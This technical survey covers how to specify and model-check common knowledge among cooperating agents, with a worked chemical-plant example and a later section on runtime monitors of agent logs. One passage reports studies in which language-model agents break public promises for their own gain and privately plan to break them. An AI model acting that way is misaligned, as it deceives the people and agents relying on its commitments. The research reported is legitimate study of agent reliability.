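3. With three links we can also reach r0. It contains no hazard, so E³ hazard fails.

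The common-knowledge set of r3 contains all four runs, including r0, so the hazard is not common knowledge. The system violates the requirement even in the run where every message arrives.

E³ fails because B does not know that A knows that B knows of the hazard. For all B knows, its reply may have been lost, and A would then not know whether the alert had arrived. Without the alert, B would not know of the hazard. The same chain starting with A does hold. A has the reply, so it knows that B received the alert, and B can only have received an alert that A sent. A therefore knows that B knows that A knows of the hazard.

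The agents' knowledge grows during r3 as follows:

| Step | What happens | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sees the hazard | A knows, but B does not |
| 1 | The alert arrives | E |
| 2 | The reply arrives | E² |

Halpern and Moses observe that each delivered message adds at most one level in this kind of exchange. If A acknowledged the reply and the acknowledgement arrived, the agents would reach E³. But the system would then have a fifth run, and the chain back to r0 would have four links. More acknowledgements would only lengthen the chain, and Halpern and Moses prove that the same problem arises whenever messages can go missing.

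A simpler requirement would miss the problem. For example, "A receives a reply within two steps of detecting a hazard" is a trace property that r3 satisfies. A HyperLTL formula for E² is also true on r3.

### A log that both agents read

Now suppose the agents use a shared log instead of messages. If A sees a hazard at step 0, it writes an entry, and both agents read the log at step 1. There are only two possible runs, one with no hazard and an empty log, and one with a hazard and a log entry. Both agents can tell these runs apart at step 1, so the common-knowledge set of the run with the hazard contains only that run. The hazard is therefore common knowledge at step 1, and the system meets the requirement with d = 1 without B having to reply.

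The log can produce common knowledge even if it is no more reliable than the messages. Suppose A's attempt to write an entry sometimes fails. This adds a run with a hazard and an empty log, which B cannot tell from the run with no hazard. The system then violates the requirement, because the hazard is not common knowledge in the new run. But whenever the entry appears, both agents see it and the hazard becomes common knowledge at once. With messages, the agents lacked common knowledge even when every message arrived.

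The log has an advantage because both agents read it in the same step in every run. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) explains why this matters. When a fact is common knowledge, everyone in the group knows that it is. It cannot become common knowledge for A before it does for B, so all the agents' knowledge must change at the same time. One of the paper's examples is a handshake, which neither person can take part in alone.

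Agents that share a clock and a deadline can gain common knowledge of the hazard even if they read the log at different times. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob a message that states when she sent it, and it is common knowledge that her messages arrive within a fixed time. Bob may receive the message early, without Alice knowing when, but once the deadline passes, it is common knowledge that she sent it. Likewise, if every agent is certain to read each dated entry within five steps, the hazard becomes common knowledge after five steps, so the designer can choose d = 5.

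### Clearance for an irreversible joint action

Clearance is whatever fact makes an action permissible, such as an operator's approval or, for an emergency shutdown, the presence of a hazard. The requirement in the table, □(act → C clear), means that clearance is common knowledge at every step when some agent acts.

Although the requirement uses the word "until", the formula (not act) U (C clear) misstates it in two ways. LTL's until requires that clearance eventually become common knowledge, so a plant that never receives clearance and never acts would violate the formula. The formula also doesn't restrict what the agents do after clearance becomes common knowledge. If that happened at step 3 and the operator withdrew clearance at step 5, the agents could still act at step 6.

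*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) shows that simpler requirements often imply this one. It starts with a single agent. Suppose a cash machine must pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. If it paid a customer without knowing that they had enough, there would be another possible run that looked the same to the machine but in which the customer had too little. The machine would pay in that run too and break the rule. It must therefore know that a customer has enough money whenever it pays them, although the rule doesn't mention knowledge.

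Moses considers group actions that are necessarily simultaneous, meaning that no agent ever performs its part unless all the others perform theirs at the same time. If a fact must be true for one of the agents to act, then it must be common knowledge whenever they act.

The four runs of the alert example show why. Suppose an emergency shutdown is safe only if A and B act at the same step, and they must never shut down when there is no hazard. Could they shut down at step 2 of r3?

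1. B acts in r3. It has observed the same things in r2, so it also acts in r2.
2. The agents must act together, so A acts in r2. It has observed the same things in r1, so it also acts in r1.
3. Again they must act together, so B acts in r1. It has observed the same things in r0, so it also acts in r0.

But r0 has no hazard, so the agents would shut down when they must not. With these messages, the only safe design is never to shut down, even though the agents reach E² in r3. With the shared log, they can shut down together at step 1.

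Moses illustrates the theorem with the firing squad problem, in which a group of agents must act simultaneously after any member receives a "go" message. The agents cannot act before the message is common knowledge. If each agent acts as soon as the message becomes common knowledge, they will act together, because this happens for all of them at the same time.

The theorem assumes that an agent's information at each step determines whether it acts. It can also cover an agent that makes random choices if we count those choices as part of its history, as Halpern and Moses do. But the other agents may not be able to observe these choices, which makes it harder to act together.

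A designer who requires the agents to act simultaneously, and only after clearance, has therefore already required common knowledge, perhaps without noticing. Stating that requirement explicitly shows what the agents' communication has to achieve. When the parts of a joint action can happen at different times, □(act → C clear) is an extra requirement, and the agents may be able to act safely with less than common knowledge.

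### Holding the same plan

Suppose the plant's agents have to choose which of lines 4 and 5 to shut first. Even if A and B both plan to shut line 4 first, A may be unable to rule out that B still has an older plan. Their plans then match, but the match is not common knowledge.

"It is common knowledge that the agents hold the same plan" could mean two things. It could mean that their plans match in every run in the common-knowledge set, even if the plan differs from run to run. Or it could mean that all the agents hold one particular plan throughout the set, so that *which* plan they hold is also common knowledge. We can express the stronger meaning by comparing runs:

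∀π₁ ∈ X. ∀π₂ ∈ X. plan_A(π₁) = plan_B(π₂)

The equals sign is short for agreement on every fact that describes a plan. A larger group needs one such comparison for each pair of agents.

If each agent always knows its own plan, the two meanings are equivalent. Suppose that the plans match in every run in X, and that A and B both hold "line 4 first" in the actual run. In any run that A cannot tell from the actual one, A's plan must still be "line 4 first". B's plan matches A's there, so B holds "line 4 first" too. The same argument applies to each further link in the chain, whichever agent supplies it, so both agents hold "line 4 first" in every run in X.

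This gives designers a simpler requirement to write, because "the plans match" is a fact about one run at a time. But the simpler requirement fails if an agent can lose track of its own plan, while the formula that compares runs does not.

### Promises made and promises kept

Agents can have common knowledge of a plan or a promise without having common knowledge that anyone will carry it out. According to *Empty Commitments* (2026), researchers on software agents first used "commitment" to mean an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and later to mean a relation between agents that has a formal life cycle. Specifications for groups need the later sense because agents act on what others have promised them.

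Suppose the scheduler in the chemical plant promises to stop deliveries to a line at step 3, so that the valve agent can shut the line at step 4. The scheduler writes the promise in a log that both agents read at step 1. There are two possible runs:

| Run | At step 1 | At step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Both agents read the promise | The scheduler stops deliveries |
| Broken | Both agents read the promise | Deliveries continue |

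At step 1, the valve agent cannot tell these runs apart, so the common-knowledge set of either run contains both. The scheduler makes the promise in both runs, so C promised holds. But deliveries stop in only one of them, so C ◇stopped fails. (The runs in the set are complete, so we can check what happens later in each of them even though we compare the agents' observations only up to step 1.)

C ◇stopped fails even in the run where the scheduler keeps its promise. It fails at the first level, because the valve agent does not know that deliveries will stop. A shared log solved the problem in the alert example, where A and B could not be sure what the other had heard. It cannot solve the problem with the promise, because the agents already have common knowledge of everything in the log.

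Experiments with language models suggest that a designer's model of the system should include the broken run. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) places language models in one-shot games where each player publicly announces an action before choosing one. The announcements are not binding, and the study finds that leading models easily break their public promises for their own gain. *When Agents Lie* (2026) extends the work to repeated games and adds a private planning stage to isolate the cases where an agent plans in advance to break its promise. The other players do not see this stage, so they cannot tell a run in which an agent plans to keep its promise from one in which it plans to break it.

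One remedy is to enforce the promise, so that a run in which it is broken becomes impossible. For example, the plant's control software could stop the deliveries automatically at step 3 if the log contains a promise to stop them. Deliveries would then stop in every run with the promise, and C ◇stopped would hold as soon as the agents read the log. A fine for breaking promises is weaker, because the scheduler could still break the promise unless we also assume that it will always avoid the fine.

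*Empty Commitments* examines promises that language-model agents make but cannot keep because of how they are deployed. For example, an agent may promise to act when some later event occurs but no longer be running by then. In a model of such a system, the agent breaks its promise in every run. By the logic's definition of knowledge, it would then be common knowledge from the start that the agent will not keep the promise, even if neither agent could work this out.

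We also have to define what counts as keeping a promise. If the valve agent no longer needs the line shut, it should be able to release the scheduler from its promise. We could then write the requirement as:

□(promised → ◇(stopped or released))

The result depends on who has the power to make "released" true. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) finds that language models often get this wrong in group chats. Smaller models keep a promise even after the party they made it to has released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, drop a promise when anyone tells them to. Nearly all the models treat the promise as binding again if a bystander says it is. A specification should therefore name the agent whose release counts. If other agents also rely on the promise, the specification should require that the release become common knowledge among them too. Otherwise,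 the repair-crew agent might send people to a line where deliveries are still arriving.

### Common knowledge of strategies

The valve agent could also rely on the promise if it knew how the scheduler decides what to do. In logic and game theory, an agent's strategy is a rule that gives its action for every possible history. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, note that most logics of strategy assume either that agents know nothing of one another's strategies or that all strategies are common knowledge. Their logic allows for levels in between by adding a list of who knows whose strategy. The entry "ba" means that agent b knows agent a's strategy, and "aba" means that a knows that b knows it.

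Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The group has to play cards in ascending order and can exchange only a limited number of hints. In a simplified version, player a sees that b holds a 1 and c holds a 2. If a tells b about the 1, b will play it, but c will still need a hint. If a tells c about the 2 instead, b may work out that the hint makes sense only if b holds a 1. The group can then play both cards using only one hint.

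Suppose a's strategy is to give c the hint if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that it has no 1. If b knows this strategy, b can infer from the hint to c that b has a 1. If b does not know the strategy, b must allow that a might have given c the same hint anyway. Even if b knows the strategy, a cannot safely rely on b's inference unless a knows that b knows it. The move therefore requires the entry "aba" as well as "ba".

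Some tasks require every level of mutual knowledge. Suppose agents a and b have inputs 0 and 1, which are common knowledge, and a must output one of them. Agent a's strategy is to choose the smaller number, but it does not announce its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that a's choice of 0 is common knowledge exactly when a's strategy is also common knowledge.

One direction of the proof resembles the chain of alerts. If "ba" is missing from the list, b does not know that a chose 0. If "aba" is missing, a does not know that b knows it. If "baba" is missing, b does not know that a knows that b knows it, and so on. A gap at any level therefore prevents the choice from being common knowledge. In the other direction, if there are no gaps, a follows the same strategy in every situation any chain can reach, so a chooses 0 in all of them.

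The result applies to promises. If it is common knowledge that the scheduler has promised to stop the deliveries, and that its strategy is to keep its promises whatever happens, then it is common knowledge that the deliveries will stop. The scheduler makes many decisions, but the valve agent needs to know only that the scheduler will keep this promise, not its whole strategy. In the example with two numbers, by contrast, knowing a's choice is the same as knowing a's strategy, because a makes only one decision.

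In the Hyper²LTL formula for common knowledge, the set of possible runs, rather than a separate list, determines who knows whose strategy. Moses points out that the same run can belong to two systems and that what the agents know in it can differ between them. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message and it arrives one step later. She knows at that point that it has arrived if messages in the system always take exactly one step, but not if messages can go missing.

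The same goes for strategies. If a designer includes only the runs in which the scheduler follows its actual program, the formula is evaluated as if that program were common knowledge. The promise may then count as safe to rely on, although the real valve agent has never seen the program. To avoid this, the designer can add the runs of every other scheduler program that the valve agent can't rule out.

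We can then represent knowledge of strategies as ordinary observations. Suppose the scheduler's program is fixed at the start of each run and at first only the scheduler can see it. If the true program appears in a log that both agents are certain to read at step 1, runs with different programs look different to both agents from then on. The program becomes common knowledge in the same way as the hazard did. If the valve agent instead reads the program privately, it knows the scheduler's strategy, but the scheduler may not know that the valve agent knows it.

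Sierra Miranda and Studer assume knowledge of strategies without explaining how agents could acquire it. Their definition also requires a strategy to give exactly one action for each history. If an agent sometimes chooses at random, publishing its program makes its possible actions common knowledge, but not the one it will take. Others can then safely rely on the agent's promise only if its program makes it keep the promise whatever the random choices are.

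### What the formulas leave open

The formulas can be evaluated only after someone has decided who belongs to the group, what each agent observes and which facts the model contains.

Whether a hazard is common knowledge depends on who is in the group. Suppose a third agent, C, joins A and B but does not read the shared log until step 5. At step 1, C cannot tell a run with a hazard from one without, so the hazard is not common knowledge among all three, although it is between A and B. Adding a member can only add links between runs, so it never makes common knowledge easier to achieve. A designer may therefore be tempted to leave out agents that are slow to receive information, even if the joint action depends on them. The designer also has to decide whether to include the human operator.

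Agents that start work in the middle of a run raise the same question. The formula has a fixed list of members, so it must either omit a new agent or treat it as a member that observed nothing before it started. If we include it from the beginning, no fact can become common knowledge until the new agent knows it.

Halpern and Moses let the analyst choose what counts as each agent's view, provided that the view depends only on the agent's own history. For the shared log, we could say that an agent observes an entry as soon as it appears, or only when the agent reads it. An experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem et al., 2026) shows that much can depend on this choice.

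In each trial, four language-model agents had short arithmetic tasks and access to the same data store. Two of them each held half of the information needed for a joint answer. Their instructions presented the store as a private workspace and did not mention other agents. When the instructions also included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", at least one agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 trials. Without those words, this happened in 1 trial out of 50. The agents still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but did not look again after their partners had written to it. A formal model that counted every entry as observed would have represented these agents as having knowledge they did not have.

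Even reading an entry does not guarantee shared awareness. The entries in the experiment did not show who had written them. In one trial, an agent stored its answer of 52, and another agent replaced it with 77 under the same name. The first agent read the new value, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52. To support common knowledge, a log must let each agent conclude that the others are reading it too.

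A specification can cover only the hazards that its basic facts describe. In Beutner and colleagues' logic, the designer must choose a finite set of these facts before writing any formula. If the designer chose facts only for gas leaks and fires, and a pipe starts to corrode, "detected" never becomes true. The formula □(detected → ○^d C hazard) is then trivially true because it requires nothing. The same happens if an agent notices a leak but its software records a faulty sensor instead.

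The designer could add a general fact such as "some agent has reported a problem". This covers unforeseen hazards if an agent reports them, but it makes only the report common knowledge. The agents could meet this requirement and still disagree about whether to shut the line, because one may think the problem is a leak and another may think it is a faulty sensor.

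## Can software decide whether a system meets such a specification?

We could check the alert example by hand because the system has only four possible runs. Most systems have too many runs to list, often infinitely many. A model checker is a program that takes a formula and a finite description of a system, and works out whether the system meets the formula.

The description is a graph. Each node is a state of the system, labelled with the facts that are true there, and each arrow leads to a possible next state. A run is a path through the graph. A small graph with loops can have infinitely many paths, so the model checker has to reason about the graph instead of checking runs one by one. How hard this is depends on the logic used to write the specification.

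### From LTL to Hyper²LTL

The results in this table come from the March 2026 version of *The Complexity of Second-Order HyperLTL* (Frenkel, Regaud and Zimmermann, 2023).

| Logic | Difficulty of model checking | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | An algorithm always finishes, and the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the input |
| HyperLTL | Tower-complete | An algorithm always finishes, but no fixed number of nested exponentials limits its cost |
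| Fixpoint fragment of Hyper²LTL | Equivalent to truth in second-order arithmetic | No algorithm can answer every case. The problem is as hard as deciding all statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers |
| Hyper²LTL | Equivalent to truth in third-order arithmetic | The same, but for statements that can also mention sets of sets of whole numbers |

"Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

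For LTL, the model checker turns the negated formula into an automaton, a machine that reads runs step by step and accepts those that violate the original formula. The checker then searches the system's graph for a path that the automaton accepts. For a fixed formula, the search time grows linearly with the size of the system.

For HyperLTL, the model checker follows several copies of the system side by side. If the formula uses only "for all runs", one search through the combined copies is enough. This covers requirements such as "once A detects a hazard, E² hazard holds". That example needs three copies, one for the actual run and one for each link, so a system with 1,000 states could have up to a billion combined states. Cohen and Lomuscio prove a similar result for the K operator in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*. If a specification requires only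 knowledge, never ignorance, checking it takes time polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the operators are nested.

Checking a formula takes more computation when it switches between "for all" and "for some". *Multiplayer Games With Incomplete Information for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) gives the example "on some run, agent 1 knows that agent 2 does not know φ". To resolve each switch exactly, the model checker has to build an automaton that accepts precisely what the previous one rejects, which can make the automaton exponentially larger. Starting from 10 states, one such increase could give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and a second could give 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

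### Why quantifying over sets is so much harder

An infinite run can encode a set of whole numbers, namely the positions of the steps at which a given fact is true. A set of runs can then encode a set of such sets. This is roughly why Hyper²LTL, which quantifies over sets of runs, has the power of third-order arithmetic. In the fixpoint fragment, rules determine each set, so a formula quantifies freely only over single runs, which correspond to second-order arithmetic. HyperLTL also quantifies over runs, but it can only compare them step by step, which is too weak to express arithmetic.

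Both problems are harder than deciding whether a given program ever stops, the best-known undecidable problem. For that problem, we can confirm every "yes" by running the program until it stops. For Hyper²LTL and its fixpoint fragment, no method can confirm every "yes", nor can any confirm every "no". Requiring sets to be smallest or largest, without the fragment's rules for building them, does not make the problem easier.

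Earlier work had only placed the fragment's difficulty between two bounds. Regaud and Zimmermann (2025) determined it exactly in *The Complexity of Fragments of Second-Order HyperLTL*. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, January 2026) still gives the lower bound as the answer.

These results describe the worst case over all formulas. Beutner and colleagues identify some forms of Hyper²LTL formula that an algorithm can always decide, such as "there is a set X" followed only by "for all runs". The common-knowledge formula does not have this form because its closure condition includes "π″ is in X". This is short for "some run in X is identical to π″", which puts a "for some" after a "for all".

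### What agents remember makes a difference

LTL with K and C, a logic designed only for time and knowledge, is also undecidable to check when at least two agents have perfect recall.

A comparison with computers suggests why. Each run is like a snapshot of a computer's memory, and each link between runs is like one step of a computation. Asking whether a chain of links leads to a run where φ fails is then like asking whether a program ever reaches a certain state. Agents with perfect recall compare whole histories, which can be of any length, so this memory has no size limit.

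Van der Meyden and Shilov, who proved this, also found two restrictions that make the problem decidable:

- **Remove "until".** This also removes "always" and "eventually", leaving only "next". We can then require that hazards become common knowledge during the first 100 steps, but not at every step for ever. Model checking becomes PSPACE-complete.
- **Remove C.** We can still require any fixed level of "everyone knows". But without further restrictions, the cost is non-elementary, as it is for HyperLTL.

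Another option is to change what the agents remember. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, compare several possibilities:

| What each agent's knowledge depends on | LTL with K | LTL with K and C |
|---|---|---|
| Its current observation | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Its current observation and a clock | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Everything it has observed | Decidable, non-elementary | Undecidable |
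| Everything it has observed, if agents communicate only by broadcasting to the whole group in the same step | PSPACE | PSPACE |

The second row, called the clock view, is often the most useful. Common knowledge at step 5 depends only on the states the system could be in at step 5, and there are finitely many of them. An agent can still remember things, but the designer has to include its memory in the system's state, such as whether it has received an alert.

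A "yes" under the clock view also holds for agents with perfect recall. If an agent's full history is the same in two runs, so is its latest observation. Perfect recall can therefore remove links between runs but never add any, so the common-knowledge set can only shrink. If a hazard becomes common knowledge among agents that forget, it would also become common knowledge if they remembered everything and otherwise behaved the same way. A "no" under the clock view may not hold with perfect recall, because the agents may have forgotten information they needed.

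In the last row, each message reaches everyone at once. The shared log in the alert example worked in much the same way. So the kind of communication that made common knowledge attainable there can also make it easier to verify.

Checking knowledge can be harder than checking LTL, despite the PSPACE entry in the table. For a fixed LTL formula, a system twice as large takes about twice as long to check. Engelhardt and colleagues show that for some fixed formulas with K, the problem is PSPACE-hard in the size of the system, even with one agent.

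*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) studies a logic with past operators and deadlines for agents with perfect recall. Nested knowledge operators must all refer to the same agent. With this restriction, model checking is decidable but may need exponential memory. The restriction also rules out "A knows that B knows", so the logic cannot express E² or C.

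### How HySO works

HySO is a prototype model checker by Beutner and colleagues for the fixpoint fragment. No algorithm can always construct the common-knowledge set X exactly, so HySO uses two approximations. The lower bound is a set that contains only runs in X, and the upper bound is a set that contains every run in X and possibly others. HySO works as follows:

1. It turns the system into an automaton that accepts exactly the system's runs.
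2. It builds the lower bound by iteration. The first round adds the starting run, and each later round applies the closure rule once.
3. It looks for an upper bound by automata learning, a technique that infers an automaton from examples of what it should accept and reject.
4. It checks the rest of the formula. For "some run in X", it looks for a run in the lower bound. For "every run in X", it checks every run in the upper bound.
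5. If the formula passes, the system meets it. HySO also checks the negated formula in the same way, and if that passes, the system violates the original. If neither passes, HySO computes closer bounds and tries again.

Step 4 makes the answers reliable. Any run in the lower bound is also in X, so it is a genuine example. If φ holds on every run in the upper bound, it also holds on every run in X.

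In the alert example, starting from r3, the first four rounds would add r3, r2, r1 and r0. There is no hazard in r0, so the lower bound shows that the hazard is not common knowledge. To show that a fact *is* common knowledge, we normally need the upper bound, because a later round might still add a run where the fact fails. But if a round adds nothing new, the lower bound is X itself, and it can show whether or not the fact is common knowledge.

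Since X is the smallest set closed under the rules, every other closed set contains it (a case of Park's theorem). HySO can therefore look for an upper bound by guessing a set and checking whether the rules would add anything to it. If they would, or if the set is a valid upper bound but contains a run that violates the property, the learning algorithm gets a counterexample and guesses again.

One of Beutner and colleagues' tests, which is not about common knowledge, shows why iteration alone isn't enough. In the starting run, a is true at the first step and never again. The rule lets a swap places with an adjacent empty step. Each round of iteration moves a one step later, so the iteration never ends. But the set of all runs in which a is true at most once is a valid upper bound, because swapping can't add a second a. Using automata learning, HySO proved in 1.07 seconds that a never occurs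 twice.

### What HySO has verified

Beutner and colleagues also tested HySO on their two-agent system, where the starting run has n steps of a followed by d for ever. The question was whether it is common knowledge that a is true at the first step. It is, and HySO confirmed this by iterating until X was complete:

| n | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.20 |
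| 10 | 19 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 199 | 102.8 |

The number of rounds is 2n − 1, one for the starting run and one for each of the 2n − 2 links to the far end of the chain. At n = 100, HySO handled the chain of 198 links in under two minutes. Each round took about half a second on average, compared with 0.2 seconds at n = 10.

Every test on the muddy children puzzle, with two, three or four children, took less than three seconds. The slowest, with four children and one round of answers, took 2.72 seconds. With four children and four rounds, the test took 1.19 seconds, probably because the extra answers let the children rule out more runs, which makes X smaller.

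These results show that the method can handle long chains, but the systems tested are tiny. Four children have only 15 possible combinations of muddy foreheads. The tests don't show how HySO would perform on a system with many agents or many kinds of message.

### Systems with finitely many runs

The problem becomes decidable if the system's graph has no loops except those that keep a run in its final state forever. The system then has finitely many runs. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde distinguish trees, in which paths never meet again after they separate, from other acyclic graphs, in which they can.

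| | Tree | Acyclic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of runs with n states | n | 2ⁿ |
| Fixpoint fragment | P-complete (polynomial time) | EXP-complete (exponential time) |
| Full Hyper²LTL | PSPACE (polynomial memory) | EXPSPACE (exponential memory) |

All four results give the complexity in terms of the size of the graph, with the formula fixed. The results for the full logic are upper bounds. If the formula is also part of the input, model checking on trees is PSPACE-complete for both the fragment and the full logic.

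An acyclic graph is harder to check than a tree because it can describe many runs with few states. Suppose a system sends ten messages, one per step, and each either arrives or goes missing. An acyclic graph needs 21 states (a starting state and two for each message). A tree for the same 1,024 runs needs 2,047 states. With 20 messages, the acyclic graph has 41 states and more than a million runs.

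For the fixpoint fragment on a tree, the model checker can mark the runs that belong to X in rounds. It stops when a round marks no new runs, so there are at most as many rounds as runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues first expand an acyclic graph into a tree, which can be exponentially larger, and then mark runs the same way. They also prove that every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

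With the full logic, the model checker may have to try every possible set of runs. It can reuse the same memory for each set, so the table gives limits on memory instead of time. For formulas on trees that use only "there is a set", the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no algorithm that always takes polynomial time. It is therefore worth writing common knowledge with a smallest set instead of "there is a set X".

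We can apply these results to a system that runs forever by looking only at its first N steps. If a fact concerns only what has already happened, cutting the runs off at step 20 still gives the exact answer at step 5, because that answer doesn't depend on later observations. We can't use the shortened runs to check anything after step 20.

We can also find the common-knowledge sets in a finite list of runs with a simple method. For each agent, we group together runs in which the agent has observed the same things so far. We then merge groups that share a run, whichever agent they come from, until no groups overlap. The remaining groups are the common-knowledge sets. Each run needs sorting only once per agent, so a computer can handle millions of runs. But the number of runs can double with every message that might go missing.

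### MCK and MCMAS

Specialised tools for checking knowledge are older than Hyper²LTL. MCK, developed in the early 2000s, supports the observational, clock and perfect-recall views, as well as the fixpoint operators that define common knowledge. MCMAS checks what groups of agents know and can achieve, but it bases an agent's knowledge only on its current observation. Beutner and colleagues describe both tools as supporting LTL with K, but *MCMAS* (2009) also lists an operator for common knowledge.

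Both tools use binary decision diagrams, which can represent a large set of states without listing each one. Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic* gives algorithms of this kind for K and C under several views, including perfect recall. Unlike HySO, the tools accept only formulas built from a fixed set of operators, so they can't compare arbitrary runs in X.

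The best evidence about scale comes from *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025), which uses MCK to analyze groups of agents that may crash. Each agent starts with a preferred value, and those that have not crashed must all choose the same value at the same time. Like the emergency shutdown, this requires a form of common knowledge, in this case among the agents that are still working.

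In one protocol, called FloodSet, every agent repeatedly sends everyone all the values it has seen. Alpturer and colleagues used the clock view, and checked when the agents know enough to decide. They also tested a version in which each agent counts the messages it received in the latest round. With at most one crash and two possible values, the times were:

| Agents | FloodSet | FloodSet with a message count |
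|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 3 | 0.15 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| 4 | 0.67 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| 5 | 6.2 seconds | Over 10 minutes |
| 6 | 73 seconds | Over 10 minutes |

Adding a fifth agent made the basic check about ten times slower, and so did adding a sixth. With six agents and up to two crashes, the check exceeded the ten-minute limit. In earlier tests without that limit, many of the failed cases ran for up to two days without finishing.

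Checking knowledge accounts for much of the running time. On a more complex protocol by Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses, the knowledge check took more than ten minutes with only three agents. MCK took about two minutes to check that five agents following the same protocol choose correctly and at the same time. That property does not mention knowledge, so MCK could use a faster method.

The textbook version of FloodSet runs for one more round than the maximum number of crashes, so three agents that allow for two crashes decide after three rounds. Checking this case with MCK showed that the agents already have the common knowledge they need after two rounds. Alpturer and colleagues then proved a general rule for any number of agents. MCK can also start from the requirement "decide as soon as the necessary fact is common knowledge" and derive a test that each agent can apply to its own memory.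 This is slower than checking an existing protocol, but it succeeded for FloodSet with up to five agents.

### Newer tools

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 make related checks easier, but most concern single runs or fixed levels of knowledge. *OmegaHyper* (2026) presents a new model checker for HyperLTL. It describes an earlier tool, AutoHyper, as the only one that can decide every HyperLTL formula on every finite system, but says that AutoHyper works only on small cases. HyperQB and HyperLasso can handle larger systems by searching runs up to a maximum length. They often find violations, but in general they cannot prove that there are none.

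Beutner and Finkbeiner propose a way to check nested knowledge that takes less computation. They treat the formula as a game in which each player builds one run, step by step. The "for some" players try to make the formula true, whatever the "for all" players do. Each player can see only the runs that come earlier in the formula, because otherwise the "for some" players could win by reacting to moves they should not know about. A winning strategy for the "for some" players proves that the system meets the formula, and others can check that strategy. But the game has one player for each run in the formula, so it can cover E² or E³ but not C.

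Other work makes the tools easier to use or extends them. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) lets engineers describe systems in Alloy, an existing modelling language, instead of a low-level format. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) check what groups of agents can achieve together, and find that checking is much faster for finite runs than for infinite ones.

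### What size of agent system is within reach?

When runs can be any length, the evidence suggests that software can check common knowledge for about three to six agents, each with a small memory. Alpturer and colleagues say that binary decision diagrams tend to work for models with up to 100 or 200 yes-or-no variables. Two hundred variables hold as much information as 25 characters of plain text, and they have to describe the whole system, including messages in transit. The model therefore can't include the full text of the agents' messages and has to reduce each one to a type, such as "alert", "reply" or "clearance".

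The chemical plant could fit within this limit because it has three agents, and a model could describe each by a few facts, such as whether it has read an alert and which plan it holds. If every agent can message every other, there are six possible messages per step with three agents, but 90 with ten. A designer can keep the model smaller by using a shared log or by checking only the agents that take part in a particular joint action.

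If a task lasts for a limited number of steps, whether software can check the specification depends more on the number of runs than on the number of agents. If twenty messages can each be lost independently, there are about a million runs, which software can sort into common-knowledge sets. With forty such messages there are about a trillion, too many to list. For larger groups, the FloodSet study suggests using a model checker to find the right rule for a few agents, then proving that the rule works for any number.

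## What can a monitor conclude from finite logs?

A model checker needs a description of everything a system can do, which may be impossible to write for a large or unfamiliar team of agents. A monitor instead checks logs of the team's runs against a specification.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats the monitor as one more agent with limited observations. This monitor answers "yes" if the specification holds in every case compatible with what it has observed, "no" if the specification fails in all of them, and "unknown" otherwise. For common knowledge, a monitor that has only logs can sometimes answer "no" but can never answer "yes".

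### A logic for finite runs

*Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* introduces Hyper²LTL_f, a version of Hyper²LTL for finite runs. Its quantifiers cover only the runs in the monitor's logs, so "for all runs" means "for all runs logged so far", and a set X can contain only logged runs. All runs must have the same number of steps. ◇p means that p becomes true before the log ends, and □p means that p stays true until the log ends.

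A monitor can receive runs in parallel or in sequence. In the parallel model, the number of runs is known in advance, and the monitor reads all of them together, one step at a time. Finkbeiner's example is a security technique that runs several copies of a program side by side with different secret inputs. A test that starts 50 copies of an agent team with different faults would also fit. In the sequential model, runs arrive one after another, and there may always be more. A deployed team that handles one job after another usually fits this model.

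In the parallel model, we don't need to quantify over sets. With three runs, we can replace "there is a set X" with "there are runs π₁, π₂ and π₃", and "φ holds on every run in X" with "φ(π₁) and φ(π₂) and φ(π₃)". We describe a smaller set by repeating a run. The translation works for any fixed number of runs, but more runs make the formula longer.

Among b runs, a chain never needs more than b − 1 links to get from one run to another, so C φ is equivalent to E^(b−1) φ. HyperLTL can therefore express common knowledge when the number of runs is bounded, although it cannot do so in general. With 50 parallel runs, a monitor can return "yes", but only about those 50, because the team might behave differently in the next run.

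### Why a violation is final

The alert example shows what happens in the sequential model. There is no hazard in r0, A's alert to B goes missing in r1, B's reply goes missing in r2, and both messages arrive in r3. The specification requires the hazard to be common knowledge two steps after A detects it. Suppose the monitor receives the runs in this order:

| Run that arrives | Common-knowledge set of r3 at step 2 | Verdict |
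|---|---|---|
| r3 | r3 | No violation so far |
| r2 | r2, r3 | No violation so far |
| r0 | r2, r3 | No violation so far |
| r1 | r0, r1, r2, r3 | Violation |

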